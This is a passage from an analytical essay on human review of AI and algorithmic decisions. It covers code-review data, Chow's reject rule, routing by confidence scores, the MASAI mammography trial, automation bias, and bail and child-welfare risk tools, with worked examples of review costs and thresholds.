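| No human review | 11 | 100 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that reviewers commented on grew roughly in proportion to the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period. It seems that each person had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and that the company approved the remaining changes without comment or left them to machines. The number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

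Reviewers approved more changes without comment even as the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, so they probably didn't read them all as closely as before. In some cases, though, the reviewer may have read everything and found nothing to object to.

He et al. compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They also received about 9% more human comments, so reviewers weren't simply approving them without scrutiny. Late in the period, the company began using AI review and automatic approval to let some changes bypass the human queue.

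### Did review get worse?

The common measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after their AI-written code was merged, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to submit a new feature.

He and colleagues reasonably interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If the new arrangement had let through many changes that broke the product, engineers would have had to reverse them.

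The merge rate shows very little about review quality, however, because it measures the reviewers' own decisions. A company that approved everything would have a merge rate of 100%. Reversals are better evidence because they depend on what happens afterwards, but somebody has to notice a problem before reversing the change. A crash is obvious, but a security hole or a slow accumulation of confusing code may go unnoticed, especially when fewer people read the code. He et al. also point out that their measures cover only a short period and miss defects, incidents and the difficulty of maintaining the code later.

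The flat figures have at least three possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught what the humans used to catch. The human reviewers may never have caught many serious errors, in which case the company lost little when they stopped. Or the additional errors may still be in the code.

A sample audit could help separate these explanations. The company could draw 300 merged changes at random from those that no human reviewed or commented on, mix them with 300 from early 2025, and have experienced engineers examine them without knowing which is which. At an hour each, this would take 600 hours, which should be manageable for a company that had several hundred engineers. If the engineers found similar rates of serious defects in both groups, the company would have good grounds to leave more of the review to machines.

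Colleagues who review a change learn how that part of the product works, which helps if they have to repair it at night two years later. They don't gain that knowledge when an automated reviewer checks the change instead, even if it finds bugs.

It is also one company, where unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects create favourable conditions for AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that develop AI software. There, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, a rate that hardly changed between early 2024 and mid-2026. The typical gap for AI-assisted pull requests was 8 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors produced it.

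Among the contributors the analysis calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before AI use was detectable, to below 30%. Their work was already reviewed less than others' at the start, but the drop is still considerable. It is consistent with what happened at the software company, where people kept reviewing as much work as they had time to read and the rest went unreviewed.

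### When a shorter review is the right choice

Shallow review can be justified when files are queuing. A reviewer who spends an extra ten minutes on one file makes everyone behind it wait ten minutes longer, and sometimes they need the time more. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, analyse this trade-off for services such as medical diagnosis, where another test improves accuracy for one patient but delays the others.

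Suppose, using invented numbers, that a benefit officer works through her own queue, a wrong decision does £600 of harm, and waiting costs each claimant £6 an hour. She has read the main documents in a file and wonders whether to spend ten minutes phoning the claimant's employer. The delay would cost each waiting claimant £1.

If she is already fairly sure of the answer, the call might raise her chance of deciding correctly by two percentage points. That is worth £12, so she should phone only if fewer than 12 people are waiting. If she is undecided, the call might add ten points, which is worth £60, and she should phone unless at least 60 people are waiting. (This ignores people who join the queue later, who would make the case for stopping a little stronger.)

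A reviewing officer should examine files less as the queue grows if delay does real harm to the people waiting and the next check is unlikely to change the decision. She should first drop additional checks on files where she is nearly certain, and keep them where the evidence could still change her mind. An instruction to spend 20% less time on every file saves the same hours, but it also cuts checks that could change a decision. If the queue became extremely long, she should decide even doubtful cases on the evidence she already has.

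The calculation changes if waiting does little harm. A taxpayer whose return is under review may hardly care whether the office finishes in June or July, so the office has little reason to rush. It also changes if a mistake does great harm. If a wrong decision did £60,000 of harm instead of £600, the officer should make even the less useful call unless 1,200 people were waiting.

A permanently overloaded office can't solve its problem with this rule. If more work arrives each month than the reviewers can finish at the proper depth, the queue never gets short enough for them to resume full reviews. The shortcut they adopted for a busy week becomes the normal procedure without anyone deciding that it should. The agency from the earlier example, with 20,000 outputs and 1,200 hours, needs either more reviewers or an open decision about which outputs to let through unread. He and colleagues likewise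 recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and monitor which code people no longer read.

A review can also be too short to count as one. An officer who has ten seconds for a file can't form her own view, and a company that relied on her approval under Colorado's rules could hardly claim that she had the time reasonably necessary. If an office can't give a case enough time, it should record the case as unreviewed. This doesn't help the claimant that day, but auditors can later count these cases, and the office can return to them when the queue is shorter.

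Reviewers may also need help knowing when to stop. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested rules of this kind in a laboratory. Managing such a system well sometimes means deciding with little or no information, or breaking off an examination before the result arrives. The study found that participants' decisions were biased. That isn't surprising, since a reviewer can see the file in front of her but usually not the people waiting. An office could show her the length of the queue and set a rule, for example that she makes the optional phone call only when fewer than 12 cases are waiting or when she can't yet tell which way to decide.

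## Which cases should get the thorough review?

The hypothetical agency spent almost half of its 1,200 reviewer hours on brief checks to find out which outputs needed a full review. Many models score each output on how likely it is to be right. If the agency could rely on that score, it could skip the brief checks and send the lowest-scoring outputs straight to full review.

### When a review is worth its cost

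The classic rule for this choice comes from research on pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described when a system should decline to classify something because the risk of error is too high. Applied to human review, Chow's rule is to send a case to a reviewer if

chance that the output is wrong × cost of the error > cost of the review

Suppose a wrong decision does £600 of harm and half an hour of review costs £15. A review is then worthwhile for any output with more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong.

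This assumes that the reviewer always finds the right answer. If she corrects only 80% of wrong outputs, the threshold rises to about 3%. If she also reverses 5% of the correct ones, it rises to almost 9%, because most of the outputs she sees are correct and she could introduce an error in any of them. An office with error-prone reviewers should therefore send them fewer cases.

For yes-or-no decisions, the rule produces two thresholds. In the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a review counts as a fifth as bad as an error. The machine decides if the estimated probability of a yes is above 80% or below 20%, and a person reviews the cases in between.

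The thresholds need not be symmetrical. If wrongly refusing an advance does £600 of harm, wrongly paying one costs £200, and a review costs £15, a benefit office can pay automatically when the chance of fraud is below 7.5%. It should refuse automatically only when the chance is above 97.5%.

Reviews also differ in cost, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that accounts for this. If the need for an interpreter raises the cost of a claimant's review from £15 to £60, she gets a review only when the chance of a £600 error exceeds 10%, while the threshold for other claimants is 2.5%. An office that finds this unfair can use the average review cost for everyone.

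### How capacity fixes the threshold

Chow's rule assumes that the office has time for every review worth doing. Most offices instead have a fixed number of hours. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best strategy has the same form in both situations. With fixed hours, the office sends on the cases with the highest expected loss from error, as many as its hours allow.

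At 85% utilisation, the invented agency has time for 2,040 full reviews a month, so it ranks its 10,000 outputs by score and fully reviews the 2,040 least certain. If these contain 55% of the 500 errors, reviewers see 275 wrong outputs and correct 80% of them, or 220. They never see the other 225 because those outputs ranked as more certain.

| Design | Reviewer hours | Errors that reach full review | Errors corrected |
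| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full review of 2,040 random outputs | 1,020 | 102 | 82 |
| Full review of the 2,040 least certain | 1,020 | 275 | 220 |
| Brief check of everything, then full review | 1,030 | 300 | 240 |

Routing by score is far better than random selection but slightly worse than the brief check. To match the brief check's 240 corrections, the 2,040 least certain outputs would have to contain 60% of the errors. The agency can test this by reviewing a random sample of the outputs it would otherwise let through.

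The agency can also combine the two designs. Suppose the 4,000 most certain outputs contain only 50 errors. If the agency stops giving these outputs a brief check, it loses 24 corrections and saves about 370 hours. It could use those hours for full reviews of about 750 doubtful outputs that the brief check had cleared. If more than 4% of those outputs were wrong, the agency would correct more errors overall.

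The threshold also helps show whether the agency has enough reviewers. Suppose the last output to get a review has an 8% chance of being wrong. Reviewing it prevents about £38 of harm on average (8% × 80% × £600) and costs £15. Reviewing the next output in line would be almost as worthwhile, but nobody has time to do it, so the agency has a good case for hiring more reviewers.

Many outputs may share the same score, especially if the model gives only whole numbers. If 1,500 outputs fall below the threshold and 1,000 sit exactly on it, the agency has room for only 540 of those 1,000. Franc and colleagues solve this by choosing among them at random. This is fairer than taking the oldest files or the first names in the alphabet. It also gives the agency a small experiment on what review achieves, because the cases chosen and those left out are otherwise similar.

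### Sending people the cases they can improve

A reviewer may do little better than the model on the cases where the model is least certain. Suppose the model gets 20% of claims with a badly scanned payslip wrong, while reviewers, who can phone the employer, get 2% wrong. For claims that depend on whether a couple has really separated, the model is wrong 30% of the time and reviewers 28%. Routing by the model's uncertainty would send the separation claims to review first, although reviewing 100 of them would prevent only two errors, compared with 18 for the payslip claims.

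*Learning to defer* is a family of methods that tries to correct this by also predicting how well the human will do. The office sends a case on if

expected cost of the machine's error − expected cost of the reviewer's error > cost of the review

When review hours are limited, the office can divide each case's expected improvement by the time its review takes and start with the cases that gain most per hour. If a payslip takes ten minutes to review and a separation takes an hour, an hour of review prevents about one error in payslips, compared with 0.02 in separations.

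To predict how well reviewers will do, the office needs records of their work on every kind of case, along with the correct answers. An office that has sent only low-scoring outputs to reviewers doesn't know how well they would do on the rest. Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, describe the same problem, called selective labels, in parole decisions. The records show whether released prisoners reoffended, but not whether those denied parole would have.

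Predictions of reviewers' accuracy also go out of date. If the office measured how accurate reviewers were with 30 minutes per file and now gives them ten, they may no longer do better than the machine on the cases they receive.

Learning to defer also leaves disputed separations to the machine, because a person would hardly do better. But the claimant may have a legal right to a human decision in such a case, whether or not the person decides better than the machine. Learning to defer is therefore suited to allocating the review hours an office has left after covering the cases that a person must decide.

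Developers sometimes train the model and the routing rule together. According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), this can make both more accurate, because the model need not learn from examples that would go to a person anyway. It requires a purpose-built system, so an office that has bought a finished model will usually have to apply a threshold to the model's score instead.

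### One radiologist or two

The strongest field test of score-based routing comes from breast cancer screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray), but many countries have too few radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a randomised trial in south-west Sweden that tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed a second reader.

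Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were 7.2% of the total.

The software also helped the radiologists read the scans. They could see the score from the start, and for scans scoring 8 or more, they could turn on marks around suspicious spots after first reading the scan without them. For roughly the top 1% of scans, they were told to call the woman back for tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

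| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, yet its radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

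A method that finds more cancers may still miss dangerous ones, so the trial's main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group than in the standard group. The uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, just within the trial's preset limit of 20% more. This is good evidence that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't establish that it is better.

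In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that the trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or *overdiagnosis* (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm). Some of the 76 additional cancers could be overdiagnosed. But the radiologists did not find more of the least aggressive early growths, where overdiagnosis is a particular concern.

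The trial tested the routing and the reading aids together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Routing alone is very unlikely to have increased detection, since it removed the second reader from more than 90% of the scans. The aids' marks and scores probably account for much of the gain. The trial therefore suggests that radiologists who have these aids can safely skip most second readings.

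A radiologist also read every scan, however low its score, so MASAI doesn't support a design in which nobody looks at 7,960 of 10,000 outputs. The closest equivalent for the invented agency would be to have one reviewer examine every output properly and use the score to decide which ones get a second reviewer, but the agency doesn't have nearly enough hours for that.

In the retrospective study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 1.7 of the software, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found and 45% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms for the other 13% of screen-detected cancers and 55% of interval cancers.

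### Why legal errors are harder to count

The Swedish researchers could measure missed errors because an overlooked tumour usually keeps growing until a doctor diagnoses it, whether or not the woman complains, and they could then find it in the regional cancer registry. But if an office wrongly refuses a woman's benefit claim, she may never contact the office again, and no registry records the mistake.

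Even when she appeals and wins, the result is another official's opinion. Laqueur and Copus note that most areas of law have no measure of the right answer comparable to a laboratory examination of a tissue sample. For example, no later event will show whether a workplace was hostile enough to break the law.

The tasks may also differ from those in medicine. In the research that Sánchez reviewed, AI helped doctors detect specific things in images. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, against 74% for those without it. Looking for a forged payslip resembles detecting something in an image, while judging whether a refugee's account is believable is closer to open-ended diagnosis. Fraudsters can also learn to stay below a threshold, a problem that doesn't arise with tumours.

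A benefit office could still use the trial's method. It could randomly assign each claim to one of two routing rules, then have a panel of experienced officers re-decide a random sample from each group without seeing the earlier decision or the score. The panel would make mistakes too, but they would affect both groups about equally. The office would learn which rule let more questionable decisions through, including those that nobody appealed.

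### When the score picks the wrong cases

Chow's rule works only if the score is *calibrated*, meaning that outputs with a stated 5% chance of being wrong are wrong about 5% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best results when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A benefit office might, for example, set one threshold for approvals and a stricter one for refusals.

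A threshold fixed by capacity depends less on accurate scores. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the score often only needs to put the cases in the right order. If a model's estimate is half the true chance of error for every output, the same 2,040 outputs still come first. The order goes wrong when the model is more overconfident about some cases than others, for instance because it was trained on thousands of ordinary payslips but few accounts from self-employed people.

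Small changes to a system can also greatly change how many cases it flags. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable setups of the same model. Each setup matched the human coders' labels 68% to 70% of the time. Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule sending any output with a score below 0.99 to a reviewer. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41% of the outputs, depending on the setup.

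Depending on the setup, the rule would flag between 90 and 4,100 of an office's 10,000 outputs, which is 45 to 2,050 hours of work at half an hour per review. In the setup with the fewest flags, the model reasoned before it answered, and the rule made almost no difference to accuracy. Unflagged outputs were 68.7% accurate, compared with 68.5% for all outputs. In the default setup, the rule flagged 36% of outputs, and the rest were 84% accurate, compared with about 70% for all outputs.

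Yorke warns that the procedure may have taken the score from a point in the text before the model had given its final answer, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But an office could easily make the same mistake, and its review rule would look unchanged from the outside. A supplier's update can also change the scores while the rule stays the same. In the mammography study, a newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%.

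Some routing methods don't use a score at all. The office runs several models, or several versions of one, and reviews the cases on which they disagree. In Yorke's experiment, this would have sent 24% of the questions to a person. All eight setups agreed on another 908 questions, but for 191 of those the shared answer differed from the human label. That is more than half of the default setup's apparent errors, and no amount of comparing the setups with one another would have revealed them. (Some of the human labels may be wrong, since many of the questions covered more than one topic.)

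Models can also give high confidence scores to wrong answers when a case is unlike any in their training data. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish these *novel* cases from *ambiguous* ones, in which the evidence fits more than one answer. The scores of many common models can reflect ambiguity but not novelty, because these models learn only where the line between two answers lies. The first claims under a new law might all fall clearly on one side of that line and so get high scores. An office can add a separate filter that compares each case with the training data and sends unfamiliar ones to a person, whatever their score.

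The most serious failure occurs when a score works well overall but badly for one group. Suppose 9,000 of the agency's 10,000 outputs concern people with ordinary documents and 1,000 concern people with foreign documents, which the model often misreads without indicating any uncertainty.

| Group | Outputs | Errors | Share of errors sent to review | Errors corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
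| Ordinary documents | 9,000 | 400 | 65% | 208 |
| Foreign documents | 1,000 | 100 | 15% | 12 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 55% | 220 |

The totals are the same as before, so the agency's monthly figures would look normal. But people with foreign documents face more than twice the error rate, and reviewers correct only 12% of the errors against them, compared with 52% for everyone else. The agency also can't find the problem by looking at reviewed cases, because so few of these errors reach review. It would need a separate random sample of unreviewed outputs from each group.

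### Stakes, reversibility and chance

In Chow's rule, the harm an error would do matters as much as uncertainty. That harm depends partly on whether the office can correct the error later. The table shows three invented files, only one of which can get the thorough review.

| File | Chance of error | Harm if wrong | Share that a later correction would undo | Expected harm | Expected lasting harm |
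| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused advance of £100 | 30% | £100 | 90% | £30 | £3 |
| Stopped rent payment | 5% | £5,000 | 20% | £250 | £200 |
| Overpaid landlord | 8% | £4,000 | 95% | £320 | £16 |

An office that gives the thorough review to the most uncertain case would choose the advance. One that goes by expected harm would choose the landlord's payment, and one that counts only lasting harm would choose the stopped rent. Lasting harm seems the best guide, because correcting the decision later may not get the tenant her home back.

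However, a reversible error does lasting harm if nobody discovers it. The tenant will notice that her rent has stopped, but the landlord benefits from keeping quiet about an overpayment. If the office discovers only half of its overpayments, the expected lasting harm in the landlord's case rises from £16 to £168. An office that plans to correct mistakes later should therefore estimate how many it will find.

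The figures for harm are rough, and some officials will object to putting a price on an eviction. They can instead use a fixed rule, such as having a person review every decision to stop someone's rent. A fixed rule is easy to explain and still works when the score is wrong. According to Yorke, some British guidance already describes sending "sensitive" as well as uncertain outputs to trained reviewers.

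Reviewing every output that stops rent payments takes hours away from other cases. If the agency had 600 such outputs and 5% were wrong, reviewers would spend 300 hours and find 30 errors. If they spent those hours on the least certain outputs instead, they would find about 80. The agency would have to decide whether 30 threatened homes matter more than 80 mostly smaller mistakes, and I think many people would say they do.

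Random selection finds the fewest errors. Fewer than 3% of the outputs the agency lets through are wrong, so 100 random reviews would find about three errors, while 100 reviews of the least certain outputs would find 13 or 14. But only random reviews can reveal confident errors like those in the foreign documents. They also give an office the records it needs for learning to defer, and a fraudster can't avoid them by working out the threshold. It makes sense to set aside a small share of review hours for them and to protect those hours in busy months, when staff will be tempted to use them for the queue.

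### A model that looks for unusual human decisions

Laqueur and Copus propose the reverse for courts and tribunals. People make the decisions, and a model selects which ones other people should review. Appeal courts now rely largely on fees and other hurdles to discourage weak appeals, or on staff who skim each case. The fees favour people with money, and skimming takes time and produces its own errors.

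Their model learns from a court's past decisions to predict how its judges would usually decide a case. The developers leave out anything that should make no difference, such as which judge heard the case, the time of day or the result of the previous case. The court then compares the prediction with the actual decision:

degree of error = |actual decision − predicted chance of a grant|

A grant counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. Suppose the model predicts a 95% chance of asylum for an applicant. If the judge grants it, the degree of error is 0.05, and the case goes to the bottom of the list. If the judge refuses, the degree of error is 0.95, meaning an estimated 95% of judges would have disagreed, and the case goes to the top.

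In a hypothetical court with 1,000 asylum cases, judges grant asylum 90% of the time in 400 strong cases, 10% of the time in 400 weak ones, and half the time in 200 contested ones. The review list would start with the 40 refusals in strong cases and the 40 grants in weak ones. By reviewing these 80 decisions, or 8% of the total, the court could cover every case that most of its judges would have decided differently.

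The proposal avoids several problems of other routing models. The court has a recorded decision for every case, so it doesn't have to guess at missing outcomes. It can also publish the model, because an applicant who manipulates the prediction gains only a review by another judge. People make both the first decision and the final one, so the model can't refuse anyone asylum, though it can delay justice for someone by ranking their case too low.

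The weak point is the definition of error. Laqueur and Copus count a decision as wrong if most judges would think so, because, they argue, the law rarely offers an objective standard. If nine out of ten judges wrongly disbelieve a certain group of refugees, the tenth judge's grants would go to the top of the list. Contested cases also get low priority, although 100 people in the example lost a case they might well have won before another judge.

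The model may also lack the fact that decided a case. For example, a judge who heard an applicant contradict himself had a good reason for an unusual refusal, but the contradiction may appear only in the transcript. A reviewer who reads the transcript can uphold the decision, so the only harm from the ranking mistake is the time she spent on the review.

Their article is a proposal, and the closest practical example again comes from mammography. In *PRAIM Studie*, a German study of 461,818 women, the software's "safety net" prompted radiologists to reconsider decisions they had just made, and they could accept or reject its suggestion. This check is quicker and cheaper than review by a second judge, but it has radiologists review their own decisions.

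An agency that uses machine outputs could apply the same idea to its reviewers by training a model on their past decisions to flag outputs that one reviewer accepted but her colleagues would usually have overridden. This would help if most reviewers examined their files carefully, but if most accepted nearly everything, the model would flag the rare override as unusual, and the agency would send its most careful reviewer's corrections back for a second look.

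## Do reviewers catch the errors put before them?

A routing rule that sends every wrong output to a reviewer achieves nothing if she accepts them all. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) concludes that people mostly cannot do the checking that governments expect of them. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on the oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. The documents rarely cite evidence that such oversight works.

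In most of the studies Green reviewed, people were poor at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Police officers in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. Green thinks part of the problem is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

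He also argues that ineffective oversight does harm, because it reassures the public and leaves frontline employees to take the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. But his department had chosen the system, and he had said it was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, the agency would have to publish a report explaining why the decision suits an algorithm, why this algorithm is trustworthy, and what evidence shows that staff can oversee it. That evidence would come mainly from experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring overrides after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts,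 has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the city council's approval.

Requiring the agency to produce evidence seems right, since it controls the files and staff needed to do so. But an experiment protects people only if it resembles the real work, and results from laboratories and real offices are more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests.

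### Mock trials with a faulty assistant

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments of this kind. In the first, 150 people recruited online in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

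Seventy-six participants saw the AI's rating first and confirmed or changed it before giving their own judgment. The other 74 judged the defendant first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. Participants could answer high, medium or low. The table shows the results for the case where the AI was wrong.

| | AI rating first | Own judgment first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right when giving their own judgment | 37% | 66% |
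| Right when confirming or changing the rating | 34% | 43% |
| Accepted the wrong rating | 20% | 14% |
| Changed the rating to "medium" | 46% | 43% |

People who judged before seeing the AI's rating did much better until they saw it. The share who were right then fell from 66% to 43%, and the remaining gap between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Few people accepted the wrong rating outright, but almost half moved to "medium". The AI's error seems to have made them doubt an answer they had good reason to give. A benefit officer can only pay or refuse, so it is hard to say which way the same doubt would push her.

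The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, with the AI wrong in three of them. The witness statements were clearer, and participants gave their own estimate of the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged first averaged 18, compared with 28 for those who had already seen the AI's rating. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. But the advantage disappeared again once everyone had seen the rating. When they confirmed or changed it, 31% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases, compared with 30% of the others.

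The large apparent benefit of correct AI ratings did not replicate. In the first experiment, 63% of the people who saw the ratings before judging got both of those cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged unaided. In the second experiment, the difference was small and could have been due to chance, perhaps because the cases had become so clear that nobody needed help.

The participants were laypeople, and their answers didn't affect any real defendants. The AI was also wrong in one case out of three. Some real tools for predicting reoffending have a similar error rate, but an office that checks payslips would hopefully have far fewer errors.

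### An override rate of 3.2%

Both experiments imitated the procedure around RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there see the tool's assessment first and then confirm or change it. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. Officials don't see the 18% figure when they use the tool.

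Officials may be rubber-stamping the ratings, but a high-risk rating isn't necessarily wrong just because the prisoner doesn't reoffend. If only 5% of the other prisoners reoffended, those rated high-risk would have been more than three times as likely to reoffend, and an official could reasonably agree with the rating. Changing a rating also takes more effort than confirming it, because a second person has to validate the change.

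The override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose an office's model produces 1,000 outputs, 40 of them wrong, and reviewers override 32, or 3.2%. They could have caught anywhere from none to 32 of the 40 errors, depending on which outputs they overrode.

| Outputs that reviewers override | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
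| 32 wrong ones | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| 32 at random | about 1 | about 31 | about 70 |
| 32 correct ones | 0 | 32 | 72 |

Without review, there would be 40 wrong decisions. An office therefore needs to know how often its reviewers override wrong outputs and how often they override correct ones. If the two rates are the same, the reviewers are no better than chance at spotting wrong outputs, however many they override. Offices can rarely calculate these rates, because they rarely know which outputs were wrong.

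### A software fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, learned by accident whether its child welfare hotline workers would catch errors in a risk score. In August 2016 the county began showing them the score, which ran from 1 to 20, to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home scored 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case. The county later discovered that a fault had put wrong values, often zeros, into the model, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

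In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers saw, using data on 11,802 referrals. They first checked that workers paid attention to the tool. Workers investigated 58% of the cases in the mandatory range before they had the tool and 71% afterwards, while the share of all referrals they investigated stayed at about 45%.

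The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When a referral belonged in the mandatory range, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the investigated referrals whose scores were too low and for 15% of the other investigated referrals in the same range.

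Workers did less well when the score was too high. They dropped 34% of all cases labelled mandatory and 43% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they could evidently tell the difference to some extent, even though each override needed approval. They still investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled families, some of whom may have needed a visit for reasons the model didn't include.

The study was retrospective, and its "correct" score is only what the model would have produced with the right data. Some of that data, such as who the suspected perpetrator was, also changed as cases developed. A worker who seemed to recognize a wrong score may therefore have heard something on the phone that was added to the database later.

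The conditions also made errors easier to catch. Workers had listened to the call, could open the original records, and had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. An office could reduce this risk by having new reviewers decide cases without the output for their first few months. They would work more slowly but would learn to read a file for themselves.

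### Judges who often disagree

Judges in two American studies readily overrode an algorithm, but it is less clear that this improved their decisions.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the score and recommendation if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd.

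The trial assigned cases for 30 months, and the published results cover 1,891 cases from the first 12 months. The judge allowed a signature bond in 74.8% of cases without the printout and 74.4% with it. Arrested people's later behaviour hardly differed either.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reanalysed the trial and found that the printout did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Their data also show that an agreement rate can overstate a recommendation's influence. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the printout and 69.9% without it, so seeing the recommendation added less than six percentage points. Any office could make the same comparison by hiding the output in a random selection of files.

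Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. A judge may override a recommendation to detain someone because she is more lenient in general, or because she thinks the algorithm has misjudged this person. To isolate the second reason, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among people the judge released − estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

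Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Bail records have the same selective labels problem as parole records. But the city assigns judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate how detained people would have behaved from similar defendants who came before more lenient judges.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. For a judge who releases 700 people, that would mean about 17 more who miss court or are arrested again. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The roughly 10% who beat the algorithm were only about six people, since the study covered 62 judges according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts.

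The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often. They were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they made better use of information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too little weight to aggravating circumstances and too much to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they also detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

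These results depend on statistical extrapolation and on the assumption that judges care only about misconduct, as the law in that city requires. Angelova and colleagues tried several other methods and definitions of misconduct and got similar results.

The two studies seem to contradict each other. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the algorithm would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own, whereas in the mid-Atlantic city it would have produced better decisions than most judges made. Yet judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates in both places, according to the Dane County data and NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the mid-Atlantic study.

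| Recommendation | Overrides in Dane County | Overrides in the mid-Atlantic city |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient (signature bond or release) | 11% | 12% |
| Strict (cash bail or detention) | 48% | 54% |

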